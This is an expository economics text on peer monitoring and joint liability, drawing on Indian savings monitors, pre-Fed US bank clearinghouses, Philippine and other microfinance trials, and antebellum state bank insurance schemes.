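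Breza and Chandrasekhar (2019), in *Social Networks, Reputation, and Commitment*, studied savers in 60 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka. Each saver set a six-month savings goal. The researchers randomly assigned some savers a monitor, another villager who received regular reports on their progress. Having a monitor increased total savings by 36 per cent on average. The effect was larger when the monitor was well connected in the village or socially close to the saver.

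These monitors had no money at stake and could not fine anyone, but about 63 per cent of them told other people how the saver was doing. Fifteen months after the experiment ended, the reports still affected how responsible villagers thought the saver was. The savers had chosen their own goals, so the result may not apply to someone who profits from misconduct and wants to hide it.

Close ties can also make members reluctant to punish a missed payment. Among the Thai borrowing groups discussed earlier, those whose members shared more with one another repaid less reliably. Groups repaid more reliably where a defaulter was more likely to lose access to loans throughout the village.

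### When the penalty falls on the unlucky

The social penalty in the earlier example made a borrower hand over everything her project earned. If the project had earned nothing, the penalty would have left her worse off by 60 without bringing the lender any money.

Suppose a hundred borrowers are all careful because they fear losing their standing, but ten of their projects fail anyway. If the village shuns everyone who defaults, those ten blameless borrowers suffer 600 of harm in total. When members can see only the default, a penalty that deters everyone from carelessness falls entirely on the unlucky. Sparing all defaulters would remove the reason to be careful, because careless borrowers could also claim bad luck.

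Members can better decide whom to penalize if they know why a project failed. Drawing on fieldwork in Guatemala, *Group Lending Under Dynamic Incentives as a Borrower Discipline Device* compares a borrowing group to an evolving jury. Members may cover the payments of someone who has had bad luck but threaten to expel someone who misuses her loan. In Peru, too, members seem to have known whom to punish after a default and whom not to. The monitors in India received reports of what people had saved. If a saver missed her goal because her child was ill, her reputation depended on whether the monitor knew about the illness and mentioned it.

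### What a bank lost by leaving the clearinghouse

American bankers in the nineteenth century could threaten fellow members of a clearinghouse with a more definite penalty than gossip. A clearinghouse was a private association of banks in one city whose members met every day to exchange cheques. If one bank owed another $100 and was owed $300, the second paid the difference of $200. New York's banks created the first clearinghouse in 1853, and more than 200 cities had one by 1914, according to *The (Dis)Advantages of Clearinghouses Before the Fed* (Jaremski, 2017). The United States had no central bank for most of this period, and clearinghouses gradually took on some of the work of one.

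To join a clearinghouse, a bank generally had to pay a fee, prove its capital and let the association examine its accounts. Members often had to hold more capital and larger cash reserves than state law required. These rules put some banks off. Of the 1,010 banks Jaremski counted in clearinghouse cities across seven states, 56 per cent became members. Hoag (2016), in *Clearinghouse loan certificates as interbank loans in the United States, 1860–1913*, adds that clearinghouses sometimes turned away small, new banks.

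Clearinghouses kept examining banks after admitting them. *How Did Pre-Fed Banking Panics End?* (Gorton and Tallman, 2016) reproduces an account of the method used in Chicago and St. Louis. The examiner arrived without notice, and the bank had to show him any books he asked for. He checked its cash, overdue loans and bad debts, and how much its own directors owed. If the bank ignored his recommendations, the clearinghouse could suspend or expel it. An examiner for the Minneapolis clearinghouse said he had an advantage over government inspectors because he could see when one firm had borrowed from several banks at once, each of which thought its own loan was safe.

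In November 1881, after rumours about the Tradesmen's National Bank, a committee of the New York clearinghouse examined the bank and told the newspapers that it was "entirely sound," which shielded it from its depositors. Five days later, according to its minutes, the committee criticised the bank's officers for weak assets, large loans to themselves and speculative investments, and warned that disaster would follow unless they reformed.

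Members of the New York clearinghouse who misused its emergency certificates in 1893 faced a fine of $100 for each offence, Hoag reports, but they could also lose their membership, which mattered far more. In a city of fifty banks, an expelled bank would have had to settle with forty-nine others separately or persuade a member to clear its cheques. Depositors would also take expulsion as a sign of insolvency, and even a sound bank could not survive if they all asked for their money at once, because it had lent most of it out. A writer in 1903, whom Gorton and Tallman quote, thought that for a bank to withdraw from the clearinghouse after a bad examination was "essentially the same thing as to close its doors."

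The National Bank of Deposit was in a similar position in May 1893. It was not a clearinghouse member and relied on a member, the Seaboard National Bank, to clear for it. Seaboard gave notice that it would stop after the National Bank of Deposit had lost many of its deposits. The clearinghouse committee then inspected the troubled bank for two hours and recommended liquidation. The bank was already in trouble before Seaboard's notice, so losing its access to clearing was not the only cause of its closure.

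### Joint liability in a panic

During a panic, depositors all over a city wanted cash, and the banks had too little to pay both them and one another. The clearinghouse then issued loan certificates to members that handed over securities or customers' promissory notes as collateral. The certificates were worth at most 75 per cent of the collateral's market value. A member could pay other members with them and keep its cash for depositors. It paid interest, usually at about 6 per cent, to whichever bank held the certificates.

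Members had to accept clearinghouse loan certificates. When the Chemical National Bank refused, the New York clearinghouse suspended it for three months. If a borrowing bank failed and its collateral did not cover the debt, the surviving members shared the loss in proportion to their capital and surplus.

New Bagehot Project's *United States*, a case study of the panic of 1890, reports that 24 of the New York clearinghouse's 66 members borrowed certificates. Suppose one of them had borrowed $750,000 against securities worth $1 million and then failed, and the securities had sold for $650,000. If the other 65 members were of equal size, each would have owed about $1,540, which gave any one bank little reason to monitor another. The securities would have had to lose a quarter of their value before the other members paid anything. In 1908 the president of the New York clearinghouse said that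 it had issued $260 million of certificates on nine occasions without any loss.

A committee checked the collateral on behalf of all the members and often examined the borrower as well. This avoided free-riding, much as a mutual insurer's inspections did. Members therefore seldom, if ever, lost money through their joint liability, and they had a much larger interest in preventing the panic itself.

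### Did members have enough reason to monitor one another?

Gorton and Mullineaux argue in *The Joint Production of Confidence* (1987) that clearinghouses monitored and in effect regulated their members, more so during panics. Depositors could not easily tell a good bank from a bad one, so each bank's reputation depended partly on the others.

In *Clearing Arrangements in the United States before the Federal Reserve System*, Weber (2012) is more doubtful about members' incentives. In ordinary times, a bank did not lose money just because another member of its clearinghouse failed. Weber compares clearinghouses with the Suffolk Bank of Boston, which ran a system for redeeming the banknotes of most New England banks from the 1820s to 1858. The Suffolk held its members' notes, lent to them, and bore any losses alone.

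*The Suffolk System* (Clement, 2010) reports that the members together owed the Suffolk about $700,000 on average in the 1830s and 1840s, and that the Suffolk's own capital was about $1 million in the 1840s. The Suffolk therefore had good reason to monitor them. Its president warned a bank in Vermont that too many of the bank's loans could not be relied on to meet its debts. If a member did not pay what it owed, the Suffolk could demand gold and silver for that member's notes, and few banks could have supplied these metals in large amounts.

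In four New England states, 24 of 354 banks failed (6.8 per cent), compared with 47 of 325 (14.5 per cent) in four other eastern states. New England may have had safer banks for other reasons, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the Suffolk. But the comparison is consistent with the earlier argument about free-riding, because a single bank that stood to bear the whole loss could not leave the monitoring to others. Weber also finds that the Suffolk did less than clearinghouses to lend to banks in a crisis. A lender that bears every loss has reason to be strict with members and cautious about rescuing them. Weber had argued in *Bank Liability Insurance Schemes Before 1865* (2011) that state insurance schemes for banks likewise controlled moral hazard only when members had both the power and the incentive to restrain one another.

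Clearinghouse members did bear some risk in ordinary times. Hoag explains that a bank could fail after the morning's exchange of cheques but before paying what it owed that day. The loss could then fall on a member that had never accepted one of the failed bank's cheques. In New York, banks that had exchanged cheques with the failed bank had to advance cash to complete the settlement, while other clearinghouses removed its transactions and recalculated what everyone owed. The risk was limited to about a day's business, much less than the Suffolk's.

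Members could lose far more in a panic. *Banking Panics and the Origin of Central Banking* (Gorton and Huang, 2002) models depositors who know that a recession is coming but not which banks are weak, so they withdraw their money from all of them. This gives sound banks a reason to monitor weak ones and help them through the crisis. The model reconciles much of the disagreement, since members can owe nothing for an ordinary failure and still lose heavily from one that starts a run. In the model, they have less reason to monitor when a panic seems unlikely. The New York committee did examine banks in calm years, but in the examples Gorton and Tallman describe, including the Tradesmen's in 1881, rumours had already begun to spread.

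### Fewer closures inside, more outside

Jaremski used the accounts of 7,202 banks in seven states between 1880 and 1910 to test whether clearinghouse members survived more often, as they should have if clearinghouses made banks more careful. In cities that had a clearinghouse, 35 per cent of members closed during the period, compared with 55 per cent of non-members. He found no significant link between a bank's measured risk and its decision to join, so there is little sign that the gap arose because better-run banks were more likely to become members.

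Jaremski also compared banks in the same places before and after a clearinghouse opened. Its arrival lowered a member's chance of closing in the following year by 1 percentage point and raised a non-member's by 3.2 points. Some of the closures in his data may have been mergers or name changes.

Safer banking seems to explain little of the members' improvement. Changes in their balance sheets would account for a fall of only about 0.17 percentage points. Jaremski attributes most of the difference to emergency loans, which only members could get, and to depositors' greater confidence in banks that the clearinghouse protected. Balance sheets may not show whether bankers chose borrowers more carefully, so peer discipline could have contributed somewhat more than this calculation suggests.

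After a clearinghouse opened, non-members placed more of their money with other banks, perhaps because they mistakenly expected the clearinghouse to protect the whole city. In a panic, non-members could not get this money back quickly and had no access to loan certificates. Exclusion was therefore a serious threat to members, but it also harmed banks that had never broken a rule.

### Members too important to expel

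Suppose a member bank's misconduct will cost the others 10 unless they expel the bank. Expelling a small bank would cost them 2 in lost business, so they expel it. Expelling a large one would cost them 60, because many of them keep money there and its closure would start runs elsewhere. They would rather tolerate the misconduct, and the large bank knows this. Threatening to expel it does not help if everyone can see that the others would lose more by carrying out the threat.

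In May 1884 the New York clearinghouse refused to help one failing member, the Marine National Bank, saying that the bank had too few assets to reopen. It lent another, the Metropolitan National Bank, enough to resume business within a day, and the Metropolitan's borrowing eventually reached $7.5 million. The examiners had found the Metropolitan solvent, which may be enough to explain the loan. But about two-thirds of its deposits came from other banks, and Gorton and Tallman think this clearly made it important enough to save. Its depositors left anyway, and it went into voluntary liquidation that November.

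Refusing help can also do more harm than it first appears to. In October 1907 the clearinghouse declined to help the Knickerbocker Trust Company, which was not a member. Over the next few days, depositors withdrew more than $20 million from another trust company. The Treasury placed $25 million in New York banks, and most of that money went to help the trusts. Sprague and Wicker, two historians of the panic, consider the refusal a serious mistake, though the runs might have spread anyway.

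The clearinghouse treated one of its own members, the Mercantile National Bank, differently that month. It found the bank solvent and agreed to lend to it, but first asked all of its directors to resign, including some it considered well qualified. The resignations punished the directors without closing the bank and frightening depositors elsewhere. The directors could hardly refuse, because the bank needed the money.

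## Microfinance trials that removed joint liability

Like the New York clearinghouse, lenders to groups rarely rely on shared liability alone, so their repayment records do not show how much it contributes to repayment. In the Philippine trial mentioned earlier, a bank removed joint liability from randomly chosen groups and kept nearly everything else the same.

### Inside a lending centre

The Green Bank of Caraga, a for-profit rural bank, used a version of the Grameen method to lend to women with small businesses. Giné and Karlan (2014), in *Group versus individual liability*, describe lending centres that typically began with 15 to 30 members of one community, divided into groups of five. Borrowers repaid a first loan of 1,000 to 5,000 pesos (about $18 to $90) in weekly instalments at centre meetings over 8 to 25 weeks. They also had to save a little each week. The size of a borrower's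 next loan depended on her repayment, attendance, savings and business growth.

If a borrower missed a payment, the other four members of her group were liable for it, and if they could not pay, the whole centre was. Even without this rule, she had reasons to repay, because she wanted to qualify for a larger loan, the loan officer would pursue her, and her neighbours would see that she had not paid.

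The bank applied the joint liability rule loosely. Giné and Karlan (2009) explain in *Group versus Individual Liability*, an earlier version of the study, that officers could choose whether to enforce it. The bank also kept lending to members in good standing while others were in default. Removing joint liability therefore changed less in practice than the written contract suggests.

### Three years without joint liability

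The first trial covered all 169 of the bank's centres on the island of Leyte. Between August 2004 and May 2005 the bank converted 80 of them to individual liability in three waves. It told members that they no longer had to repay one another's loans, but did not tell them that they were part of an experiment. Researchers often saw them clap at the news. The centres still met every week, and members still made their payments in front of one another. The bank also moved the groups' shared savings into personal accounts, without changing how much each member had to save.

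The 3,285 women borrowing in August 2004 had all joined under joint liability, so the conversion could not change how they had been selected. This matters because, in Ghatak's model, screening alone can raise repayment. If the women had been repaying because their neighbours monitored and pressed them, and the neighbours did so only because they were liable, default should have risen after the conversion.

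Giné and Karlan found no significant increase over three years in any of six repayment measures. The table gives three of these measures for the original clients, with 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Measure | Average | Estimated effect of removing liability | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly instalments missed | 7.5% | +0.5 points | −2.2 to +3.2 points |
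| Share of the loan overdue when it ended | 0.2% | −0.1 points | −0.3 to +0.1 points |
| Loans with anything overdue 30 days later | 3.1% | +1.1 points | −1.1 to +3.3 points |

The article's text gives the last estimate as a fall of 1.1 points, but its table of results shows a rise.

The amount of money overdue barely changed. Even at the top of the confidence interval, the extra money overdue at the end of a loan was only about 0.1 per cent of what the bank had lent. The estimate for the share of loans with something still overdue after 30 days is much less precise. It allows for an increase of 3.3 percentage points, which would have roughly doubled that share. The trial therefore rules out a large loss to the bank, but many more borrowers may have fallen slightly behind.

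The original clients also took loans about 925 pesos smaller after the conversion, on an average of 6,844, and smaller loans may be easier to repay. Giné and Karlan therefore looked separately at 2,985 loans that the bank made before the conversion but that fell due after it. The conversion could not have changed the size of these loans, and default on them did not rise either.

### Did members stop monitoring one another?

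In November 2005 the researchers asked members how many instalments others in their centre had missed over the previous three months. Women who had joined recently answered less accurately in converted centres than in centres that kept joint liability. Their average error was about a quarter of an instalment larger, compared with an overall average error of about two-thirds of an instalment. Among the original clients the difference was about a third as large. Members of both kinds of centre were equally likely to know what business another member ran and whether she had missed any payments.

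Giné and Karlan take this as evidence that members monitored one another less. They add that members may have forgotten, or never learned about, missed payments they did not have to help cover. In either case, joint liability seems to have given members some reason to keep track of one another, but knowing less about one another did not noticeably increase default.

Monitoring may have had little default to prevent. On average, a borrower had about 14 pesos overdue when her loan ended, which would have cost each of the other four members of her group about 7 US cents, too little to justify a special trip. These arrears do not include missed payments that neighbours had already covered, so the researchers also asked women how often they had struggled to pay. The original clients gave similar answers in both kinds of centre, which makes it less likely that neighbours' payments had been hiding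 a serious problem.

### Friends, strangers and weekly meetings

The effect varied with how well connected a borrower was. Before most of the conversions, a surveyor asked each woman to stand up at a meeting. Other members raised their hands if they were related to her, had known her since childhood, had bought something from her, or visited her every week. Removing joint liability led to higher arrears among women with few of these ties than among women with many. Of the four ties, only buying from her had a clear effect by itself. Measures of trust, such as whether others asked for her advice, made no clear difference.

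A shopkeeper whose neighbours see her default may lose their business whether or not they are liable for her loan. This fits the evidence on social collateral, though well-connected women may simply be more reliable. The weekly meetings continued after the bank removed joint liability, so everyone could still see who paid. The trial cannot show what would have happened if the bank had ended the meetings too.

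Members of converted centres knew their new members better than members of other centres knew theirs. This is surprising, since people who must pay for a newcomer's default have more reason to choose someone they know. Giné and Karlan suggest that members had been reluctant to invite friends and relatives whom they might later have to punish. New members of converted centres also reported less difficulty paying, which suggests that joint liability had been keeping some reliable borrowers away.

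Conversion added about 2.8 active borrowers per centre, where the average was about 15. Converted centres were also an estimated 13.7 percentage points less likely to dissolve, though this result was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The bank's total lending did not change significantly, perhaps because both original and new clients took smaller loans.

### New villages and reluctant loan officers

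The first trial could not show whether a bank could start new centres without joint liability. In a second trial, Giné and Karlan randomly assigned 124 villages to one of three types of loan before the bank began lending there. The bank was to offer joint liability in 43 villages and individual liability in 41. In the other 40, members were to be liable for one another only until they had repaid their first loans.

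After about two years, repayment did not differ significantly among the three. Loans with individual liability were 1.8 percentage points less likely than those with joint liability to have anything overdue after 30 days, but chance could easily explain this difference. On average, 6.8 per cent of loans had something overdue.

However, the bank opened centres in only 68 of the villages. It entered 27 of the 43 assigned to joint liability, 23 of the 41 assigned to individual liability and 18 of the 40 that were to switch. Some of its officers did not want to lend without guarantors. If they avoided the riskiest villages where borrowers would not guarantee one another, individual loans would have looked safer in the trial than they would have been across all the villages.

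Officers also spent about 90 minutes more per week collecting payments at each new centre with individual liability than at one with joint liability. Giné and Karlan noted in 2009 that this could explain why default was no higher. On Leyte, the officers' diaries showed no significant increase in their work, but the diaries covered only one week. Women who left converted centres there were less likely to have been pushed out by other members and more likely to have been pushed out by an officer. The bank's staff may have taken over some of the discipline that members had provided, so neither trial fully separates the effect of joint liability from the effect of loan officers' work.

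### When repayment breaks down

Giné and Karlan suggest that screening and monitoring by members might matter only in extreme circumstances, and that these may not have been common enough during the three years to change the average default rate. They also describe research on a wave of defaults in India, where a Muslim organisation issued a fatwa that forced Muslims to default on their microfinance loans. People who had borrowed through several groups tended to default on loans from the groups with more Muslims, where they would have had to cover more of other people's debts.

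In 80 per cent of the groups, members repaid either everything or nothing, compared with only 20 per cent of neighbourhoods. If general pressure from neighbours had caused the defaults, one would expect whole neighbourhoods to behave alike too. The pattern suggests that joint liability spread default from one member to another, as in Besley and Coate's model. In a crisis, joint liability can therefore have a large effect on repayment that harms the lender.

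### The trial in Mongolia

*The Impacts of Microfinance* (Attanasio, Augsburg and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial in rural Mongolia that randomly assigned villages to joint-liability loans, individual loans or neither. Access to joint-liability loans led more women to run businesses and raised households' food consumption. Individual loans did not significantly reduce poverty. But as in the Philippines, the two kinds of loan had similar repayment rates.

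These differences would not have shown up in repayment alone. According to Attanasio's 2014 registry entry for the trial, women with joint-liability loans became less likely to give money to family and friends, while those with individual loans became more likely to do so. Joint liability may have discouraged borrowers from spending the loans on things other than their businesses, much as neighbours in Stiglitz's model keep one another from misusing loans.

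Members may also have been more willing to start a business because they expected help if it failed. VoxDev's *By allowing risk sharing, joint-liability lending can foster entrepreneurship among microcredit borrowers* favours this explanation, which does not require members to monitor each other.

VoxDev says the trial in Mongolia held the loans' other features constant. Giné and Karlan disagree, because borrowers with individual loans had to provide collateral, which could have kept their repayment high without help from neighbours. Neither contract required regular meetings, so the trial also does not show what joint liability adds to a group that already meets every week.

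### The Indian lender that changed the other way

One study found better repayment under joint liability. In 2007 an Indian lender switched from individual to group loans. *Liability Structure in Small-Scale Finance* (2010), an earlier version of the study, names the lender as Saath. In the published version, Carpena, Cole and colleagues (2013) compared the same borrowers under both contracts. Under group liability, borrowers were 11 per cent less likely to miss a monthly instalment and 20 per cent less likely to miss a compulsory savings deposit.

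Saath did not choose at random which borrowers to switch. Giné and Karlan point out that, along with liability, it changed the interest rate, the size of instalments and the way people paid. Borrowers who had dealt with the lender individually became part of a group, whereas the converted centres in the Philippines kept their groups and removed only joint liability. Some of the improvement at Saath may therefore have come from belonging to a group.

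The two results may not conflict. If joint liability reduced missed instalments by 11 per cent in the Philippines, removing it would have raised them from 7.5 to about 8.4 per cent. That 0.9-point increase is well within the first trial's confidence interval, which extends to 3.2 points. A missed instalment is also less serious than a default, since the borrower may pay a week later, so Saath's borrowers could have become more punctual without the lender recovering much more money.

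### Why lenders moved away from joint liability

Several large lenders had changed their methods before these results appeared. BancoSol in Bolivia converted much of its group lending to individual liability. Grameen began to let defaulters renegotiate their loans without involving the group. ASA in Bangladesh expanded quickly with individual loans but kept group meetings. According to *Group lending without joint liability* (de Quidt, Fetzer and Ghatak, 2016), Bandhan in India made most of its loans through groups without joint liability and had 3.6 million loans outstanding in 2011.

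Giné and Karlan cite figures from MIX, a database of microfinance lenders. The share of lenders that made only individual loans rose from 25.8 per cent in 2007 to 36.6 per cent in 2009. The share that made only group loans fell from 22.6 per cent in 2006 to 13.4 per cent in 2009, and about half made both. But "group" in these figures may refer to how a lender collects repayments rather than who is liable, and lenders with a joint-liability rule often fail to enforce it.

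A later paper by the same three economists, *Commercialization and the decline of joint liability microcredit* (2018), also found a decline in joint liability in the MIX data. Joint liability remained common, however, covering about 30 per cent of the world's microcredit market between 2008 and 2014.

Clients disliked the tension that joint liability caused, and some left because of it. Safe borrowers repaid other members' loans more often than others repaid theirs. Over time, members of a group also began to want loans of different sizes. A woman who borrows 1,000 pesos may be unwilling to guarantee a neighbour's loan of 5,000, since the neighbour's default could cost her more than she borrowed.

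These burdens act like extra interest. A lender that wants to keep its clients has to compensate for them, perhaps by charging less interest, so a for-profit lender may earn more from individual loans. In de Quidt and colleagues' 2018 model, competition between lenders also reduces the use of joint liability. If so, lenders could have abandoned joint liability even if it improved repayment, because it cost them more than it brought in.

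### Helping a friend without having to

Borrowers can cover one another's payments even when the contract does not require it, which De Quidt and colleagues call implicit joint liability. In their 2016 model, borrowers help because they would lose a valuable friendship if they refused. The contract can leave borrowers free to decline when they cannot afford to help.

Suppose two women each owe 100, and one has earned nothing. The other values her access to future loans at 250. Under joint liability, both lose that access unless the lender receives the full 200. The number of loans repaid depends on what the successful woman has earned and how much she values their friendship.

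| Her income | Joint liability | Individual liability, friendship worth 40 | Individual liability, friendship worth 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 300 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

With an income of 150 she cannot pay both debts, so under joint liability she would gain nothing by paying her own. Under individual liability she pays it and keeps her access to loans. With 300 she can pay both, and joint liability gives her a reason to do so even if the other woman means little to her. Under individual liability she can choose whether to pay the other woman's debt. The lender's best arrangement therefore depends on how strong the borrowers' ties are and how often one of them can afford to pay the other's debt.

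De Quidt and colleagues estimated the size of these effects in a simulation. If a friendship was worth 10 per cent of the loan, borrowers were about 32 per cent worse off with individual loans and voluntary help than with joint liability. If it was worth 50 per cent, they were slightly better off with individual loans. Joint liability lost its advantage when borrowers' incomes tended to rise and fall together, because several could then be unable to repay at once, and the rest could not cover all their loans.

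This model could explain why women with stronger ties did relatively better after the conversion in Leyte. But side loans between members became less common in converted centres, which would be surprising if voluntary help had fully replaced the old obligation. The decline was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

Meetings may help build the relationships that make voluntary help possible. De Quidt and colleagues describe an experiment among groups with individual liability in which more frequent meetings strengthened members' ties and later improved repayment. A lender that drops joint liability may therefore have good reason to keep holding meetings.

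### Giving one borrower more reason to monitor

Some researchers have tried to improve joint liability instead of removing it. *Reviving Joint Liability Contracts*, a 2025 working paper, argues that when all members have the same terms, each may rely on the others to do the monitoring, or they may all default together. It proposes giving one member, the lead borrower, a lower interest rate so that she has more reason to monitor the others.

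The researchers tested this in an experiment with microfinance clients in urban Bolivia, and peer monitoring rose by 17 to 20 per cent. Another version of the paper reports that repayment rose too, particularly among people who found joint liability acceptable. Making decisions in an experiment involves less conflict than questioning a neighbour about money she really owes. Borrowers who dislike joint liability might also avoid such loans, as some seem to have done in the Philippines.

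## Peer inspection compared with a central inspector

The Bolivian experiment gave one borrower a cheaper loan so that she would monitor the others. A lender can instead send its own inspector to visit each borrower once, so that borrowers don't each leave the monitoring to someone else. But he may know less about the borrowers than their neighbours do. If he earns the same salary whether they repay or default, he loses little by doing the job badly.

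### What one inspector saves

In the earlier group of four, a peer's visit to A costs 0.8 and corrects A's carelessness half the time, which saves the other members 3 in total on average. Suppose an inspector from the nearest town costs 1.5 a visit because he has to travel, and corrects A's carelessness only 40% of the time because A can fool him more easily. His visit saves the other members 2.4 in total on average.

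| Who visits A | Average saving | Average cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer, every time | 3.00 | 0.80 | 2.20 |
| The inspector, every time | 2.40 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| All three peers, every time | 3.00 | 2.40 | 0.60 |
| Three peers who each decide alone | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

A reliable peer does better than a central inspector. Although the inspector costs more and finds out less, he still does better than peers who duplicate one another's checks or rely on one another to do them.

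The members then have to trust the inspector. Diamond (1984), in *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring*, considered savers who rely on a bank to monitor the firms that borrow their money. If every saver had to check the bank, delegating would gain them little. Diamond argued that a bank with many borrowers needs very little checking.

Suppose a banker lends 100 to each of a hundred borrowers, who each owe him 120, and promises his depositors 10,000 in total. He can pay them if at least 84 borrowers repay. Each borrower repays 90 per cent of the time if he monitors her and 80 per cent if he does not. He therefore falls short about 2 per cent of the time if he monitors and about 81 per cent if he does not. The depositors can close down any banker who fails to pay, without inspecting his loans, and they will rarely punish a diligent one. If he had only one borrower and owed 100,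 he would fall short 10 per cent of the time with monitoring and 20 per cent without, so depositors could infer much less about his work from a shortfall.

The argument depends on the borrowers' fortunes being largely independent. If a drought can ruin all hundred at once, depositors can't tell whether the banker was careless or unlucky. It also depends on the banker having something to lose, which may not be true of a salaried inspector.

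### Why a neighbour may cost less

In *Monitoring by Peers or by Delegates?*, Conning argues that joint liability can be worthwhile even if peers know no more than a central inspector, though better knowledge is the usual argument for using peers. Each borrower both runs her own business and monitors her neighbour, and a single reward can motivate her to do both. Conning calls this incentive diversification.

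Suppose two borrowers' projects each succeed nine times in ten if the borrower takes care and somebody checks on her, and eight times in ten if either the care or the check is missing. Care costs 10 and a check costs 4. A borrower with an individual loan must keep at least 100 when she succeeds, or 90 on average, for care to be worth its cost to her. An outside monitor with no money at risk must receive at least 40 when she succeeds, or 36 on average, even though the check costs him only 4. Together they take an average of 126 from the project's earnings.

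Now suppose the borrowers check each other, and each keeps 112 if both projects succeed and nothing otherwise. Neglecting either job lowers a borrower's chance of getting the 112 from 81 to 72 per cent, which costs her about 10 on average. That is enough to make her do both jobs. She receives only about 91 on average, which leaves more of the project's income for the lender, who may then be willing to make a loan that would otherwise lose money.

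The advantage shrinks if the outside monitor watches many borrowers. By Diamond's reasoning, his average pay could then fall close to the 4 that each check costs him, bringing the total to about 94. Borrowers who check each other also have to do the checking themselves and bear more risk, since each ends up with nothing 19 per cent of the time instead of 10. A summary of Conning's argument, *Monitoring by Delegates or by Peers?* (2005), warns that a joint-liability contract is not enough by itself to make peers monitor. *Group Lending Model Under Sequential Moves* (2010) points out that borrowers may even agree not to monitor at all, to save themselves the trouble.

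### Village cooperatives and a laboratory

Members of rural German credit cooperatives were liable for what the cooperative borrowed, often without limit, and a borrower usually needed a cosigner. In *Thy neighbor's keeper*, Banerjee, Besley and Guinnane (1994) modelled a cooperative designed to give members a reason to monitor, and used data from nineteenth- and early twentieth-century Germany to test competing theories of how these cooperatives work. In their model, a cosigner applies more pressure when she has more at stake, so the cooperative can control how closely members watch one another by setting how much each could lose.

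The Leer cooperative gave a borrower more time because of an illness in the family, which an inspector from Berlin would probably not have known about. But villagers could also be too lenient with a friend or make mistakes in the accounts. From 1889, German law required an outside auditor to examine each cooperative at least every two years, so the cooperatives did not rely on peers alone.

*Moral hazard and peer monitoring in a laboratory microfinance experiment* (Cason, Gangadharan and Maitra, 2012) compared sessions in which borrowers could pay to monitor one another with sessions in which the lender could pay to monitor them. When monitoring cost peers less than it cost the lender, peer monitoring led to more loans, more monitoring and better repayment. When the cost was the same, the results were mostly similar. This suggests that peers did better because monitoring was cheaper for them,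 and gives little support to the idea that joint liability itself has a large advantage. However, participants in a laboratory don't have to keep living near someone they have reported.

Field evidence from Paraguay links more peer monitoring to better repayment. *Moral Hazard, Peer Monitoring, and Microcredit* (2010) describes an experiment that measured how willing borrowers were to monitor under incentives like those of group liability. Researchers then followed the borrowers' real loans for six months. Members of groups with above-median monitoring were 36 per cent less likely to have a problem repaying. People who like to monitor may also choose more reliable partners, so the monitoring may not explain the whole difference. The study also did not compare peer monitoring with monitoring by a central inspector.

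### Three commissioners and ninety banks

American states tried both kinds of inspection on a larger scale before 1865. Banks then issued their own paper money, which people could exchange for gold or silver at the issuing bank. If the bank failed, anyone holding its notes could lose money, including labourers paid in them. Six states made banks help pay for one another's failures. New York, Vermont and Michigan set up insurance funds, while Indiana, Ohio and Iowa used a mutual guarantee, which made the surviving banks pay directly.

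New York's fund, created in 1829, had about 90 member banks at its peak in the late 1830s, according to Golembe and Warburton's *Insurance of Bank Obligations in Six States During the Period 1829-1866* (1958). Three commissioners had to examine each bank three times a year. If they divided the work equally, each had to complete an examination about every four days, including travel. They could ask a court to close a bank only if it was insolvent or had broken the law, so they could not stop a solvent bank from making foolish loans.

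The commissioners could not own bank shares, which kept them impartial but gave them no direct financial stake in the banks' safety. Weber, whose research compares these schemes, thinks most supervisors were competent and cared about their careers and reputations. But he argues that they would have had another reason to prevent bank failures if those failures had cost them money.

The banks had little reason to help the commissioners. Each paid half of 1 per cent of its capital a year until it had contributed 3 per cent, and resumed payments at the same rate if failures depleted the fund. A bank with $100,000 of capital therefore paid at most $500 a year, however many others failed. During the debate on the law, a legislator named Hubbell warned that the fund would relax the "public scrutiny and watchfulness which now serve to restrain or detect malconduct."

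New York combined central inspection with some oversight by the banks themselves. Until 1837 the banks chose two of the three commissioners, and any three banks could request an extra examination of another. The governor began appointing all three commissioners only after that, a few years before the worst failures.

*An Antebellum Lesson* (Clement 2010), an article about Weber's research, reports that four member banks failed in 1841, with claims of more than $1.7 million against a fund of $572,000. Three more failed the next year, and their claims also exceeded what was left in the fund. The state sold bonds to borrow nearly $1 million and had paid all the creditors by the end of 1847. Noteholders who could not wait usually had to sell their notes at 30 to 50 per cent below face value. Creditors of a Vermont bank that failed in 1839 waited twelve years.

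### A seat on the board for every branch

Indiana set up its mutual guarantee in 1834. Its State Bank supervised 13 "branches" and did no banking itself. Each branch was really an independent bank with its own shareholders and profits. If a branch failed and its assets did not cover its debts within a year, the others had to pay the rest.

Each branch sent one director to the State Bank's board, and the state legislature appointed the president and four other directors. The board received monthly reports and had to examine each branch at least twice a year. It could limit a branch's dividends and lending. It could also close a solvent, law-abiding branch, and had to do so if the branch was "mismanaging its affairs" in a way that endangered the others.

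Each branch shared the others' losses but not their profits, which gave it a reason to be strict. Suppose a branch wanted to start lending to canal builders, and expected to gain 10 on average while exposing the other branches to an average loss of 2. The lending would be worthwhile overall, but the other branches would gain nothing from it, so their directors would have reason to vote against it. Indiana's board could therefore have been too cautious, while New York's commissioners, who had no stake in failures, might have been too lenient.

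Ohio set up a similar system in 1845, with about 34 branches and a board on which every branch had a seat. None of Indiana's branches failed, but four of Ohio's did. The surviving Ohio branches redeemed all the failed branches' notes, first through a special assessment and then from a fund that every branch had paid into on joining. The guarantee did not cover deposits, so some depositors may have lost money.

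| | New York | Indiana | Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | About 90 at peak | 13 | About 34 |
| Supervisors | Three commissioners | Board with a director from each branch | Board with a member from each branch |
| Power to close a solvent bank for bad management | No | Yes | Yes, if it disobeyed an order |
| Cost to an average member if another failed | At most 0.5% of capital a year | About 20% of capital | About 5% of capital |

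### Exposure and the power to intervene

Weber thinks member banks need both the incentive and the power to restrain one another. New York's banks had little of either, while Indiana's had both. Ohio's had the power but, in Weber's view, less incentive, because each stood to lose only about a quarter as much of its capital as an Indiana branch did. Ohio's branches had less to lose because they guaranteed only one another's notes, while Indiana's guaranteed all debts, and because Ohio had more branches to share a loss.

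Suppose each branch has capital of 100, and bad lending raises a branch's chance of failing by two percentage points. Stopping bad lending at one branch saves each of the others 0.4 on average in Indiana and 0.1 in Ohio. If a director of another branch would have to spend time worth 0.2 to investigate properly, his branch gains from the investigation in Indiana but not in Ohio.

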